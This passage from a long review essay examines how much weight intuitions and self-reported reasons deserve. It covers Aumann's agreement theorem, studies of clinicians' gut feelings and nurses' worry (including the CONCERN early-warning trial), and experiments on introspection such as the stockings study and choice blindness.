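The problem would disappear if both coins were known to land heads 60 per cent of the time. Ann would then say "60 per cent" after seeing heads and "40 per cent" after seeing tails. Bob could work out which side she had seen without her mentioning it, compare it with his own coin and announce the answer. This works because Bob knows what she might have seen and what she would say in each case.

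### Why intuitions do not fit the theorem

Lewis does not know this about van Inwagen. If van Inwagen says he is 95 per cent sure, Lewis cannot list the insights van Inwagen might have had, or say how confident each would have made him. Van Inwagen could not make the list either. He may not even be able to separate the effect of his insight from the effect of what he already believed, and the example of the two people who fell from 90 to 80 per cent shows how much that can matter.

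The assumption of shared priors is also strong because, as Kelly points out, it means that the people already agree about what any piece of evidence would show. Later researchers weakened some of Aumann's conditions but could not drop this one. Philosophers who have discussed the same arguments for years and still disagree apparently do not meet it. Kelly concludes that the theorem does not apply to disagreements between people with the same evidence. If people have private evidence, the theorem could apply in principle, but only if they would agree about what that evidence showed once they had shared it, and Van Inwagen and Lewis have no way to find out whether they would.

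Necessary truths raise a further difficulty. The usual rules of probability give every truth of logic a probability of 1, as if people had already worked out all the consequences of what they believe. If reasoning alone could settle the question of free will, two such reasoners would already have settled it and would have nothing to discuss. Theorists can allow for mistakes in reasoning by including "possibilities" that are in fact impossible, but it is much harder to say what probabilities people should give them. The defender of van Inwagen in *Reasonable Disagreement* counts such models against Bayesian theory. His opponent replies that a theory which handles a wide range of problems should not be rejected because it conflicts with a few intuitions, since some of those are probably wrong. That is a fair defence of the theory, but it leaves open what probabilities people should give to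 the impossible "possibilities".

The independence of philosophers' intuitions is also doubtful. Van Inwagen jokes that two philosophers may agree about everything if one was the other's student. Ten philosophers who learned the same examples from the same teacher may all have the same intuition without providing ten independent pieces of evidence. Easwaran's rule would still count each of them separately, and could make a hearer almost certain that the intuition is correct.

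The rule also rewards overconfidence. If van Inwagen were 80 per cent sure that free will is incompatible with determinism and Lewis were 80 per cent sure that it is not, their odds would cancel and both would move to 50 per cent. If van Inwagen said 95 per cent instead, the result would be about 83 per cent in his favour. That result would make sense if people who say 95 per cent are right that often about such questions. Otherwise, van Inwagen could move the result just by being more confident.

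A record of past judgements would do much to solve these problems, as it does when a hospital has compared a nurse's warnings with what happened to the patients. A hearer could then learn how much weight a given level of confidence deserves without knowing its source. Kelly noted in 2010 that such records are much easier to obtain for weather forecasters than for people who answer metaphysical questions. Lewis could take van Inwagen's confidence as a reason to look at the arguments again, but he had no good way to quantify how much weight it deserved.

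## Doctors' gut feelings and nurses' worry

Medical researchers can collect the kind of record Lewis lacked by comparing a doctor's hunch about a sick child with what happens to the child. *Clinicians' gut feeling about serious infections in children* (Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues, 2012) used records of 3,890 children and teenagers who had seen a family doctor or community paediatrician in Flanders, Belgium, about an illness that had lasted no more than five days. Most such patients have a virus that clears up by itself. Only 21 of the 3,890 later spent a day or more in hospital with a serious infection, usually pneumonia or a kidney infection.

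At the end of each visit, before any test results came back, the doctor recorded two judgements. The "clinical impression" was whether the illness seemed serious, given the child's history, appearance and physical examination. The "gut feeling" was an intuitive feeling that something was wrong, even if the doctor was unsure why. Later, a panel that did not know the doctors' judgements decided which illnesses had been serious infections.

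### A feeling that something is wrong

The cases where the two judgements conflicted are the most informative. The doctors had the impression that 3,369 of the children were not seriously ill, but six of these turned out to have a serious infection.

| | Serious infection | No serious infection |
|---|---|---|
| Gut feeling | 2 | 44 |
| No gut feeling | 4 | 3,319 |

The doctors had a gut feeling about 2 of the 6 infected children and 44 of the 3,363 others, which gives a likelihood ratio of

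(2 ÷ 6) ÷ (44 ÷ 3,363) ≈ 25.5

Before the doctor's feeling is considered, the probability that one of these children has a serious infection is roughly 0.2 per cent (odds of 6 to 3,363, or about 1 to 560). If the doctor has the feeling, the odds are multiplied by 25.5 to about 1 to 22, a probability of a little over 4 per cent. If the doctor doesn't have it, the probability falls from 0.2 to about 0.1 per cent.

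A colleague who hears only "I have a bad feeling about this one" should therefore take the risk much more seriously, although the feeling will be a false alarm 22 times out of 23. Van den Bruel and colleagues recommend that inexperienced doctors who have such a feeling examine the child fully, ask a more experienced doctor for advice and give the parents careful instructions about what to watch for. They do not suggest sending every such child to hospital.

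The likelihood ratio is imprecise because it depends on two children. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 7.9 to 82, and the estimate would have been half as large if the doctor had had no gut feeling about one of them. But even a ratio of 7.9 would raise the risk to 1.4 per cent. The estimate for all 3,890 children was similar, at 22.4, based on 13 correct gut feelings. The researchers also counted "unsure" as a gut feeling, so some of these judgements were more tentative than they appear in the table.

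Doctors did not always act on the feeling. They did not refer nine of the 21 infected children at the first visit, although they had recorded a gut feeling about four of the nine. One was a five-year-old with a normal temperature who was drowsy and did not laugh. The doctor suspected a stomach virus and a cold, but the child had a bacterial infection of the lymph vessels.

### What set off the feeling

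Van den Bruel and colleagues then looked for recorded features that predicted a gut feeling about a child who did not seem seriously ill. Doctors were more likely to have one if the child had had convulsions, had lost weight, was breathing fast or did not laugh. They were less likely to have one if the child had a cough or diarrhoea, and temperature made no difference. One of the strongest predictors was the parents' concern that this illness was unlike any the child had had before, which multiplied the odds of a gut feeling by 36. The researchers may have encouraged this link by telling the doctors beforehand that such feelings could come from a mother's unusual anxiety.

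A doctor's gut feeling may therefore come partly from what a parent has noticed. Parents know how their child behaves with an ordinary cold, and may be able to tell that this time is different without being able to say how. If a doctor tells a colleague about both her own gut feeling and the mother's worry, the colleague may count the mother's evidence twice.

The recorded features together explained only about a third of the variation in gut feelings. Someone who had only those features could not have reliably worked out which children the doctors were uneasy about, so the gut feelings contained information that the recorded features did not. Some of this information may have been about the child, drawn from signs that the form had no box for, but some may have reflected differences between anxious and relaxed doctors, or chance.

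One way to find out would be to compare children with the same recorded signs and see whether those who gave the doctor a gut feeling were more often infected, but six infections are far too few for that. The results do show that the feeling added information to the doctor's considered impression, which already took the history and examination into account.

The odds of a doctor having a gut feeling were about 5 per cent lower for each additional year since medical school, but more experienced doctors' gut feelings were no more accurate. Van den Bruel and colleagues suggest that doctors gradually become aware of what triggers the feeling and make it part of their clinical impression. If so, they develop in the opposite way to Horsey's chick sexers, who start with an instruction and end up unable to explain what they do. But the researchers did not follow individual doctors over time, so older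 doctors may have trained differently.

### Emergency doctors in Riga

A smaller study, *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling* (Urbane, Gaidule-Logina and colleagues, 2019), found a much weaker effect. It included 162 children with fever at a hospital emergency department in Riga, Latvia, and 46 of them had a serious bacterial infection. Doctors had a gut feeling in 23 of those 46 cases and in 19 of the other 116, which gives a likelihood ratio of 3.1.

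Urbane and colleagues write that gut feeling was "not significantly predictive" of infection, but their figures show that it was. The confidence interval runs from 1.9 to 5.1, which excludes 1, the value for a worthless sign. If gut feelings were worthless, a difference this large would turn up in fewer than one in a thousand such studies. When a doctor had a gut feeling, the probability of infection rose from 28 to 55 per cent. The researchers may have meant that the feeling was too weak a sign to rely on alone, which is reasonable, since half of the infected children gave their doctors no such feeling.

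The feeling that a child was *not* seriously ill was more informative. Doctors had this feeling about 44 of the 115 uninfected children for whom they answered the question, but only 2 of the 46 infected ones. That gives a likelihood ratio of 8.8 in favour of no serious infection, though the interval is again wide (2.2 to 34.8).

Several differences could explain why the sense of alarm was weaker evidence in Riga than in Flanders. The emergency doctors had usually not met the child before, so they could not tell whether a quiet child was always quiet. Other staff saw the least urgent patients, who would have been the easiest to tell apart from the seriously ill. The Riga researchers also counted "unsure" as no gut feeling, whereas Van den Bruel and colleagues had counted it as a gut feeling.

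The Riga doctors' feelings may also have been less tacit. In 21 of the 23 cases when a gut feeling was correct, the doctor had also noted a recognised warning sign, such as drowsiness, shortness of breath or poor circulation. Urbane and colleagues conclude that the feeling may depend on conscious evaluation. That is plausible, although a doctor who ticks a box for drowsiness may be reacting to something else. The researchers did not ask about clinical impressions, because the doctors had found it confusing to distinguish them from gut feelings. The study therefore could not test whether gut feelings added anything to clinical impressions.

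A likelihood ratio from one group of doctors can be badly wrong for another. If the Riga hospital had used the Flemish figure of 25.5, it would have estimated the chance of infection after a gut feeling at 91 per cent instead of 55.

### Scores and lists for nurses' worry

Nurses often need to persuade someone else to act on such a feeling. They spend more time with hospital patients than doctors do and may notice a decline before the patient's pulse, breathing or blood pressure clearly changes. *When Nurses Worry* (Byrne, Massey and colleagues, 2025) describes nurses' worry as both intuitive and deductive, and dependent on knowing the patient. Some hospitals let nurses call an emergency team because of worry alone, and at one hospital worry prompted nearly a quarter of the calls. But the paper also cites research in which many nurses did not call the team even though they were concerned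 and knew that the patient met the criteria for a call.

One way to make worry easier to report is to turn it into a number. Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019), in *The fifth vital sign?*, asked nurses in four units at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota to score each patient from 0 to 4 at the start of every shift, and to update the score if their view changed. A score of 0 or 1 meant the nurse did not think the patient was getting worse, and scores from 2 to 4 meant increasing worry. The researchers collected scores for 31,159 patient-shifts (one patient during one shift).

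The risk of transfer to intensive care rose with the nurse's worry score. On an average day, a patient had a 0.15 per cent chance of needing a transfer. In the 24 hours after a score of 3 or 4, the chance was 2.6 per cent, with a likelihood ratio of 17.8. After a score of 4, it was 5.8 per cent, with a ratio of 40.4. (The article's discussion mistakenly gives the higher ratio for scores of 3 and above.)

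The ratios may exaggerate how much the nurses foresaw, because a worried nurse calls for help, which can itself lead to a transfer. Romero-Brufau and colleagues therefore had reviewers read the records of 492 suspected deteriorations without seeing the nurses' scores, and the reviewers confirmed 77 per cent of them. Nurses with less than a year's experience were right 68 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for the others. The researchers could not tell how much of this accuracy came from intuition, because the nurses also knew their patients' measurements.

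A score is most useful if it means the same thing whoever gives it. When a nurse and a senior nurse independently scored the same patient, their scores matched 70 per cent of the time. Much of that agreement could be due to chance, because nurses gave about three-quarters of all patients a 0. If these patients were typical, two nurses scoring at random in the usual proportions would have matched about 62 per cent of the time.

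Telling someone about the worry did not ensure a response either. When nurses raised a score to 4 during a shift, they called a doctor or other senior clinician in 98 per cent of cases, but the clinician came to the bedside in only 43 per cent. Some clinicians may have dealt with the problem by telephone or left it to the emergency team. But the researchers had not explicitly told them about the score, and nobody yet knew that a 4 had a likelihood ratio of 40, so the clinicians had only a nurse's word that she was very worried.

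Clinicians might respond more readily to a worry that comes with reasons. *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients* (Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues, 2015) reviews 18 studies to find out what makes nurses worry, partly to help them put their intuitions into words. It reduces 170 descriptions to 37 signs and then to ten general indicators. Some are close to ordinary measurements, such as changes in breathing or circulation. Others are things a nurse could point out to a colleague, such as restlessness, a failure to recover as expected, or "a look in the eyes".

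The tenth and last indicator, "knowing without a rationale", includes gut feelings, a sixth sense and being unable to put a finger on what is wrong. The list was meant to put intuition into words, but this indicator is for intuitions that nurses could not explain. It appeared in 11 of the 18 studies, and only one other indicator appeared as often.

All 11 were among the 13 qualitative studies of how nurses recognise that a patient is getting worse. The other five studies analysed the reasons for nurses' calls to emergency teams, and "knowing without a rationale" appeared in none of them. Perhaps nurses usually wait to call until they can point to a sign. Or perhaps they call because of a feeling and then give whatever sign will sound acceptable, in which case the recorded reasons are not the real ones. The evidence in the review is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

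An inexperienced nurse can still learn from the list what to look for, but not how much weight to give each sign, because the researchers gathered the signs from cases in which nurses were worried and did not count how often patients who stayed well also had them. Romero-Brufau and colleagues report that a Dutch score based on nurses' answers about signs of this kind has since done better than criteria that use vital signs alone.

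### Worry inferred from charts

A nurse who never mentions a worry may still show it in what she does. She may check a patient's blood pressure every two hours when the ward requires it only every six, or withhold a drug that slows the heart because a patient whose pulse is usually 90 now has a pulse of 60. *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti and colleagues, 2025) gives these examples to explain CONCERN (Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by RNs), a computer program that infers nurses' concern from how they keep patients' electronic records.

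*Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors* (Rossetti, Knaplund and colleagues, 2021) describes how an earlier version worked. For vital signs, the program mostly used how often nurses took measurements, whether they took them at unusual times and whether they added comments, rather than the values themselves. Comments about oxygen levels were especially informative. Nurses told the researchers that they write such comments when they keep having to give a patient more oxygen to hold the reading steady. A doctor who looked only at the reading would not know that the patient needed more oxygen to maintain it.

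The program also searched nurses' notes for certain topics, including pain, confusion and "general concern", so it used some of what nurses wrote as well as what they did. It combined this information with the time of day and the length of the patient's stay, and gave each patient a green, yellow or red score every hour.

The researchers compared CONCERN with two widely used scores based on vital signs. In a statistical model that included all three, a red CONCERN score was associated with 6.7 times the risk of an adverse event, and a high reading on either of the others with less than 1.8 times the risk. They also report a lead of 42 hours, meaning that a red score was about as informative about an event 48 hours later as a high vital-sign score was about an event 6 hours later. It doesn't mean that the program detected each patient's decline 42 hours sooner. The adverse events included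 calls to the emergency team, which nurses often make, so the program may have been partly predicting what worried nurses would do next.

Columbia University Irving Medical Center's article *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* quotes Sarah Rossetti, who led the work, as saying that CONCERN makes nurses' "expert instincts visible". But the developers trained it to predict whether patients would get worse, not whether nurses would say they were worried. Nurses may check a patient more often for reasons other than worry, such as a doctor's request. Colleagues see a colour, from which they can learn that something about the nurse's behaviour is a bad sign but not what she noticed.

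Staff could click on the colour to see which factors had produced it, such as unusually frequent measurements. These factors may explain the program's score with complete accuracy, but they are not the nurse's reasons. A doctor who learns that a nurse has measured a patient's breathing eight times since midnight still has to ask her why or go and see the patient.

In Faulkner's terms, colleagues treat the nurse's charting as evidence, like a thermometer reading. She is not telling them anything when she takes a blood pressure, so they cannot be taking her word for it. One advantage is that a nurse who is afraid to speak up, or who has not yet noticed that she is worried, can still influence her patient's care. But she cannot qualify or correct a message she did not know she was sending.

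### What the CONCERN trial tested

Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues first reported a large trial of the program in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (2024), and *Nature Medicine* published it in 2025. They randomly divided 74 units in four American hospitals into two groups, and nurses, doctors and other prescribing staff saw the scores in only one group. The trial covered 60,893 hospital stays between October 2020 and October 2022.

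Patients whose staff could see the score had a 35.6 per cent lower risk of death (confidence interval 22 to 47 per cent). Of these patients, 0.55 per cent died, compared with 0.95 per cent of the others. NEJM Journal Watch, which summarises medical research for doctors, puts this at one death avoided for every 250 patients. The first group was also 24.9 per cent more likely to have an unplanned transfer to intensive care. Their hospital stays were about 4 per cent shorter, according to a 2026 correction of the original report, which had put the difference at 11.2 per cent.

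Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings* that a transfer to intensive care can mean either that a patient got worse or that staff recognised the problem in time. More transfers together with fewer deaths suggest that staff acted sooner.

The researchers counted only the first serious event in each patient's stay, so a patient who moved to intensive care and died there counted as a transfer and not as a death. Showing the score could therefore have lowered the recorded number of deaths just by increasing transfers. This probably does not explain the whole result. At the rates in the units without the score, the units with it would have had about 314 deaths and 447 transfers. They had 181 deaths and 505 transfers, or about 133 fewer deaths but only 58 more transfers.

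The researchers also excluded patients who received a do-not-resuscitate order before any of these events. If a red score prompted doctors to discuss such orders earlier, some dying patients would have dropped out of the group with the score. Counting all deaths, whatever came before them, would avoid both problems.

Even if the score did save lives, the trial does not show that it did so by conveying what the nurses knew. The trial compared units that displayed the score with units that did not, and the units with the score also had staff training, posters and a coloured icon beside each patient's name. No unit displayed a score calculated from vital signs in the same place, so another warning system might have worked as well. No unit had nurses enter their own worry, as the Mayo Clinic had, so the trial does not show whether inferring nurses' concern from their behaviour works better than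 asking them about it.

Other trials show that an accurate warning is not enough to reduce deaths. In *A trial of a real-time Alert for clinical deterioration* (2013), 10.4 per cent of patients with an automated alert died, compared with 1.2 per cent of those without one. Yet notifying a nurse about the alerts did not reduce deaths or transfers to intensive care. Yin and colleagues pooled trials of similar prediction programs, excluding CONCERN, and found no clear effect on deaths. They suggest that such programs can fail because nobody is clearly responsible for responding, or because staff already know about the problem. The second explanation seems less likely for CONCERN, because even if the nurse already knows, her colleagues often don't.

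A later study, *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* (Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues, 2026), tested whether nurses' charting adds anything to the usual clinical data. The researchers trained models to predict cardiac arrest or death 12 hours ahead. They judged the models by the F-measure, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of events the model detects. If both shares were a quarter, the model would score 0.25.

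| Information used | F-measure |
|---|---|
| Clinical data, such as vital signs | 0.16 |
| Nurses' charting patterns | 0.19 |
| Both | 0.25 |

The model with both kinds of information did better than either of the others, so the charting patterns must contain something that the clinical data do not. This is the best evidence that CONCERN adds to what doctors can already see in the record. However, the result is only about prediction, and a score of 0.25 still means many missed events, false alarms or both. It also does not show that the extra information was tacit. A nurse who adds a comment about oxygen may know exactly why she is worried and be able to explain it.

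Using the score may also change the behaviour it depends on. Rossetti and colleagues planned to update the program every three months in case nurses began to keep records differently. They decided this was unnecessary after a check partway through the trial, but habits could still change over a longer period. If a hospital required checks every two hours for everyone, frequent checks would no longer distinguish the patients nurses were worried about. A nurse who learns that extra measurements can turn a patient's icon yellow may also start taking them for that reason. She would then be using the chart to tell her colleagues that she is worried, and they would have to decide whether to believe her.

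## Stockings, photographs and rented homes: do people know why they chose?

Hospital records cannot show whether nurses' stated reasons for calling an emergency team are the real ones, because nobody knows for certain what prompted the call. Psychologists can avoid this problem with experiments. They change something that affects people's choices, ask people why they chose as they did, and see whether anyone mentions it.

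The best-known experiment of this kind came about by accident, when Nisbett and Wilson were trying, without success, to vary how clothes smelled. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes how they set out the clothes in shops and presented the task as a consumer survey. In one survey, 52 passers-by judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings in a row was the best quality. The pairs were identical, yet people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left.

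When the researchers asked for reasons, nobody mentioned the position of the stockings. When they asked directly whether position could have had an effect, almost everyone said no, usually with a worried glance at the interviewer. Nisbett and Wilson remark that knit, sheerness and weave seem plausible reasons for liking stockings, while their place on a table does not. But the pairs were identical, so none of those qualities could explain why anyone preferred one of them.

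Other experiments had similar results. Students who had memorised the words "ocean" and "moon" together were more likely to answer "Tide" when later asked to name a detergent. On average, such word pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answers, from 10 to 20 per cent. The students could still recall the pairs, but explained their answers by saying their mother used Tide or they liked the box.

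In an older experiment by Norman Maier, people had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart for anyone to hold both. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord swinging, and they typically found the answer within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third said this had helped them, even after persistent questioning. Some people had first seen him twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he knew was useless. All of them credited the twirling and said the swinging cord had not helped.

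People also credited things that had made no difference. Students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. The researchers cut a description of the baby's messy crib from some students' copies. The cut had no detectable effect on how moving students found the passage, but 86 per cent of those who had read the description said it had added to the impact.

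Nisbett and Wilson admit that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their experiments cannot show how often people are wrong in everyday life. They add that they were bad at picking these situations, because their own predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate than the reports people gave.

### Explaining oneself as an outsider would

Nisbett and Wilson suggest that people who cannot observe what moved them still answer readily because they use general theories about what causes what, many of them learned from their culture. A man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people may only have asked himself why anyone enjoys parties, and then checked that nobody he strongly disliked was there. Polanyi had said that people know more than they can tell, and Nisbett and Wilson replied that people sometimes also give explanations that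 go beyond what they can know.

Such theories are often right. A man who dislikes a stranger for hitting him knows why, but so does anyone who saw the blow. Nisbett and Wilson therefore argued that a correct report shows awareness only if it is more accurate than the report of an observer who has just a general description of the situation.

Nisbett and Nancy Bellows applied this standard in an experiment with a job applicant's file. They varied five things: whether the file described the applicant as attractive, whether she had an excellent academic record, whether she had spilled coffee during her interview, whether she had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. Women who read the file rated the applicant in four ways and then said how much each factor had influenced each rating. Other people, who never saw a file, said how much they thought such factors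 would influence them.

| Rating | Correlation of readers' reports with actual effects | Correlation of readers' reports with outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | .94 | .99 |
| Sympathy | .14 | .84 |
| Flexibility | .11 | .77 |
| Liking | −.31 | .89 |

The readers knew what had affected their ratings of intelligence, but the outsiders' guesses were just as accurate, with a correlation of .98. For the other three ratings, the readers' reports were largely unrelated to the actual effects but still closely resembled the outsiders' guesses. One would expect this if both groups were using the same theories.

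The readers' reports about intelligence were faithful, since they agreed with what had driven the ratings, but they may not have been grounded. A report is grounded when the process it describes helps to cause it. A reader who had rated the applicant as unintelligent because of the spilled coffee might still have cited her academic record, because people think judgements of intelligence depend on it. An ungrounded report is most likely to be wrong about the unusual judgements that an audit should catch.

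The experiment is weaker than it looks in the table. Each correlation compares only five factors, so a correlation of .11 is compatible with a strong relationship in either direction. The similarity between readers and outsiders is better evidence, because it appeared in all four ratings. Critics also objected to the statistical tests, and a reanalysis found signs that the readers did have some access to their own thinking. Each woman read only one version of the file, so the researchers could work out what influenced the women as a group but not individually.

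### What the shoppers may have known

Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, object that the stockings experiment did not show that position caused the shoppers' choices. Shoppers may have judged the pairs one at a time from left to right. If a shopper prefers the latest pair whenever it seems at least as good as the earlier ones, and the pairs are identical, she will often choose the one on the far right. If she had started from the other end, she would have chosen the one on the far left. She would therefore be correct to deny that she chose the stockings because they were on the right. Nisbett and Wilson had themselves guessed that shoppers put off choosing until they had looked around.

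This is a good objection to the question the interviewers asked. A shopper who denied that position mattered could perhaps have said that she went along the row and stuck with the last pair. But the objection doesn't make the usual reasons for liking stockings better explanations, since the order in which she looked would have affected her choice and differences in quality could not have. Sher and Winkielman (2014) agree with Newell and Shanks that evidence of unconscious influence is only as good as the questions researchers use to measure awareness, but think Newell and Shanks understate how much evidence there is.

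The 2025 article *Telling Just What We Know* argues instead that introspection is about the process of deciding, whereas the stockings experiment asked people about the causes of that process. A shopper might know that she compared the pairs, hesitated and settled on one, but not know what made her choose it. That may be a sensible limit on what to expect from introspection, but it doesn't help someone who wants to use a judge's reasons to check a judgement, because that person usually needs to know what caused the judgement.

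Nisbett and Wilson conceded that shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. They also conceded that, in some of the experiments, people may have been right that something else mattered more than the factor the researchers had changed. They acknowledged that the experiments tested only what people could say seconds or minutes afterwards, and that people might do better if someone trained them to observe their own thinking and interrupted them in the middle of it.

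### Reasons for a choice not made

The stockings experiment also cannot show that any particular shopper was influenced. Someone who chose the pair on the far right might have chosen it wherever it lay. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to detect individuals giving false reasons.

They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive one. The experimenter then slid the chosen photograph across the table and sometimes asked the participant to explain the choice. For three of the 15 pairs each participant saw, the experimenter handed over the face the participant had *not* chosen, using a conjuring trick with a second card hidden behind each photograph.

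Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13 per cent) when they happened, and no more than 26 per cent even counting those they picked out afterwards. They did not notice more often when the two women looked very different. Those with unlimited time to choose noticed more often than those given two or five seconds, but still missed most of the swaps. Johansson and colleagues named the effect choice blindness.

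Participants who had missed a swap then explained a choice they had not made. Some clearly confabulated, giving reasons that could apply only to the face in their hand, such as having chosen a woman for her dark hair when they had chosen a blonde. A few gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as liking the woman's smile when the face in their hand was solemn. Three raters who did not know which photographs had been swapped found explanations of real and false choices equally emotional, detailed and confident.

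Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, looked harder for a difference between people's explanations of their real choices and of swapped ones. They collected 480 explanations from 80 new participants, some of whom they encouraged to talk for up to a minute. They analysed 391 of these, after removing the swaps that participants had noticed and some unusable recordings. One participant said that a face they had rejected looked kind and reminded them of a good friend. The researchers compared the two sets of explanations for vocabulary, complexity, hesitation and known signs of lying, and used a computer to compare their meanings. None of the differences they found was large enough to stand out, given how many they had tested for. The same methods readily distinguished men's explanations from women's, so they were able to detect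 some differences.

The earlier paper raises the possibility that confabulation is normal and that proof is needed to show a report is truthful. The similarity between the two sets of explanations does not establish this, because people's reasons for their real choices may have been accurate and still sounded just like the false ones. The similarity does mean that a listener cannot rely on fluency, detail or confidence to tell which reasons are genuine.

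Petter Johansson told the British Psychological Society's digest that interviews after the experiment had ruled out the possibility that participants noticed the swaps but were too polite to say so. The interviewers first asked whether anything had seemed odd, then asked more pointed questions. They described an experiment with swapped faces to those who still hadn't mentioned a swap, and 84 per cent of this group said they would have noticed such a change. Many were astonished to learn that it had just happened to them, a reaction that would be unlikely if they had been hiding what they saw.

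Participants might also have retained some trace of their choice without mentioning it. Requiring them to say, after each photograph, whether they had chosen it would probably have caught more of the swaps. Johansson and colleagues accept this, and have no doubt that most people would have spotted the swaps if told to look for them. But they wanted to know what people notice in an ordinary situation, where they have no reason to be suspicious.

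A more serious difficulty is that participants may never have memorised the faces properly, or may have forgotten them during the two seconds or so that the card was hidden. They would then have looked at the photograph in front of them and said what was attractive about it. They could have described their tastes accurately while giving a false account of their choice. Johansson and colleagues reply that it would be odd for people not to take in the features they were supposed to be choosing by. That is a fair point about choices that matter to people, but it is less convincing about a choice between two strangers whom the researchers had roughly matched for attractiveness.

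A later experiment by some of the same researchers suggests that people keep track of what they did as well as what they wanted. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found that people confidently rejected the face they had wanted if a wrong movement had led to it.

### A hundred choices between homes

The shoppers had no real difference to report, and the people with swapped photographs had to explain a choice they had not made. Neither experiment tested whether people know how much weight they give to considerations they have deliberately compared. To study this, earlier researchers had asked clinical psychologists and stockbrokers how much weight they gave to each kind of information, then worked out the actual weights from their judgements. The stated and actual weights differed considerably, but Nisbett and Wilson were struck that they agreed at all,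 and suggested that these professionals were only repeating rules from their training.

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, argue that the older research made a basic mistake by assuming that everyone weighs all the information, when many people take shortcuts. A woman who truthfully says she chose a home purely by its size can appear to be wrong if the researcher's method assumes that she weighed everything else too.

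In their first two studies, 488 people made 100 choices between pairs of imaginary homes to rent. A table described each home by nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In a third study, 235 people chose between real films using nine ratings of features such as plot and dialogue, and afterwards had to watch the trailer for one they had chosen. Participants had to wait seven seconds before each choice. The instructions told them to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to report it.

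The researchers first had to work out each person's weights from the choices. In the standard model of such choices, a home's value is

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

where each x is the home's score on an attribute, from 0 to 1, and each w is the weight the person gives that attribute, from −1 to 1. An unwelcome attribute such as traffic has a negative weight. Suppose that home A scores 0.9 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen, home B scores 0.5 and 0.9, and they are otherwise equal. Someone who gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen 0.20 will value A at 0.715 and B at 0.555. For someone with the opposite weights, A is worth 0.33 and B 0.775. The first person will tend to choose A and the second B, so their choices are evidence of their weights.

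The model also allows for inconsistency. The probability of choosing A is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k(V_A − V_B)))

where k measures how reliably the person picks the home with the higher value. If k is 10, the first person will choose A about 83 per cent of the time. A computer can then search for the weights that best explain all 100 choices.

To allow for shortcuts, Morris and colleagues fitted six versions of the model to each person's choices. The weights could be finely graded, equal for every attribute that counted, or zero for all but one. In each case, the person might consider how much better one home was on an attribute, or only which home was better. In tests on simulated choices, the procedure recovered the weights almost perfectly and identified the right shortcuts for more than 80 per cent of the simulated people. Some of the mistakes that real people appeared to make may therefore have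 been modelling errors.

After their last choice, participants rated how much they had cared about each attribute. They also read descriptions of the three shortcuts and said whether they had used them. Morris and colleagues then correlated each person's nine reported weights with the nine inferred from that person's choices.

| | Homes, same choices for everyone | Homes, different choices for each person | Films |
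|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation | .80 | .86 | .57 |
| Without people who used only one attribute | .75 | .82 | .52 |
| Named their whole method correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

About half of the people choosing homes used only one attribute, so they could get a perfect correlation just by naming it. The second row shows that these people were not the main reason for the high averages. The average correlations were still .71, .80 and .42 for only each person's three most important attributes, so participants knew more than which attributes they had ignored.

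Morris and colleagues described the studies of homes to 147 decision scientists, whose predictions of the correlation were too low, averaging .44. The highest prediction was .80, which only three of them made. Senior academics were furthest off, with an average of .32. The scientists were right, however, about how many people would name their whole method correctly, predicting 36 per cent.

People therefore knew much more about what they had weighed than about how they had combined it. The researchers compare the scores for method with the one in six expected from random guessing, which is easy to beat. About 40 per cent of participants had used the full weighing, so someone who guessed it for everybody would have been right about as often as the participants were. The participants' answers were still somewhat informative, since people who had used a particular shortcut were about twice as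 likely to report it as people who had not.

The averages also hide large differences between people, whose accuracy ranged from almost perfect to worse than chance. Some of this variation may be noise, because a correlation across nine attributes is a rough measure. Accuracy also depended on which method people had used, how well the model fitted their choices and how well they had understood the questions, but together these explained at most about a quarter of the variation. None of the personal differences measured reliably predicted accuracy, including reasoning ability, experience with such choices and people's ratings of their own self-insight.

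### Why it matters to beat an observer

Accurate reports do not by themselves show that people observed how they were choosing. Someone might notice that she kept picking the larger home and conclude that size mattered to her. Morris and colleagues compare this to noticing that you have been humming a song and working out that it is in your head. Or she might know that size matters to most people and assume that it matters to her too.

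To test these explanations, the researchers paired 421 new participants, the observers, with people from the studies of homes and films. Each observer saw the other person's 100 choices, pressed the button that person had pressed for each one, and then answered the same questions about how that person had chosen. Only the observers could earn a bonus for accuracy.

The observers could draw inferences from the same choices and had, on average, the same general ideas about what people want in a home or a film. If the original participants had relied only on these, the observers should have done about as well. But the observers' average correlations were roughly .63 for homes and .32 for films, which were .17 and .25 lower than the participants'. The participants must have used something the observers lacked. They were also somewhat better at naming the whole method, although the evidence for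 that is weaker.

This result exceeds the standard that Nisbett and Wilson set, because their outsiders had only a general description of the situation, while these observers saw every choice. It is good evidence against the view that people explain their choices *only* as an outsider would. But the observers did well enough to suggest that people still partly explain their choices that way.

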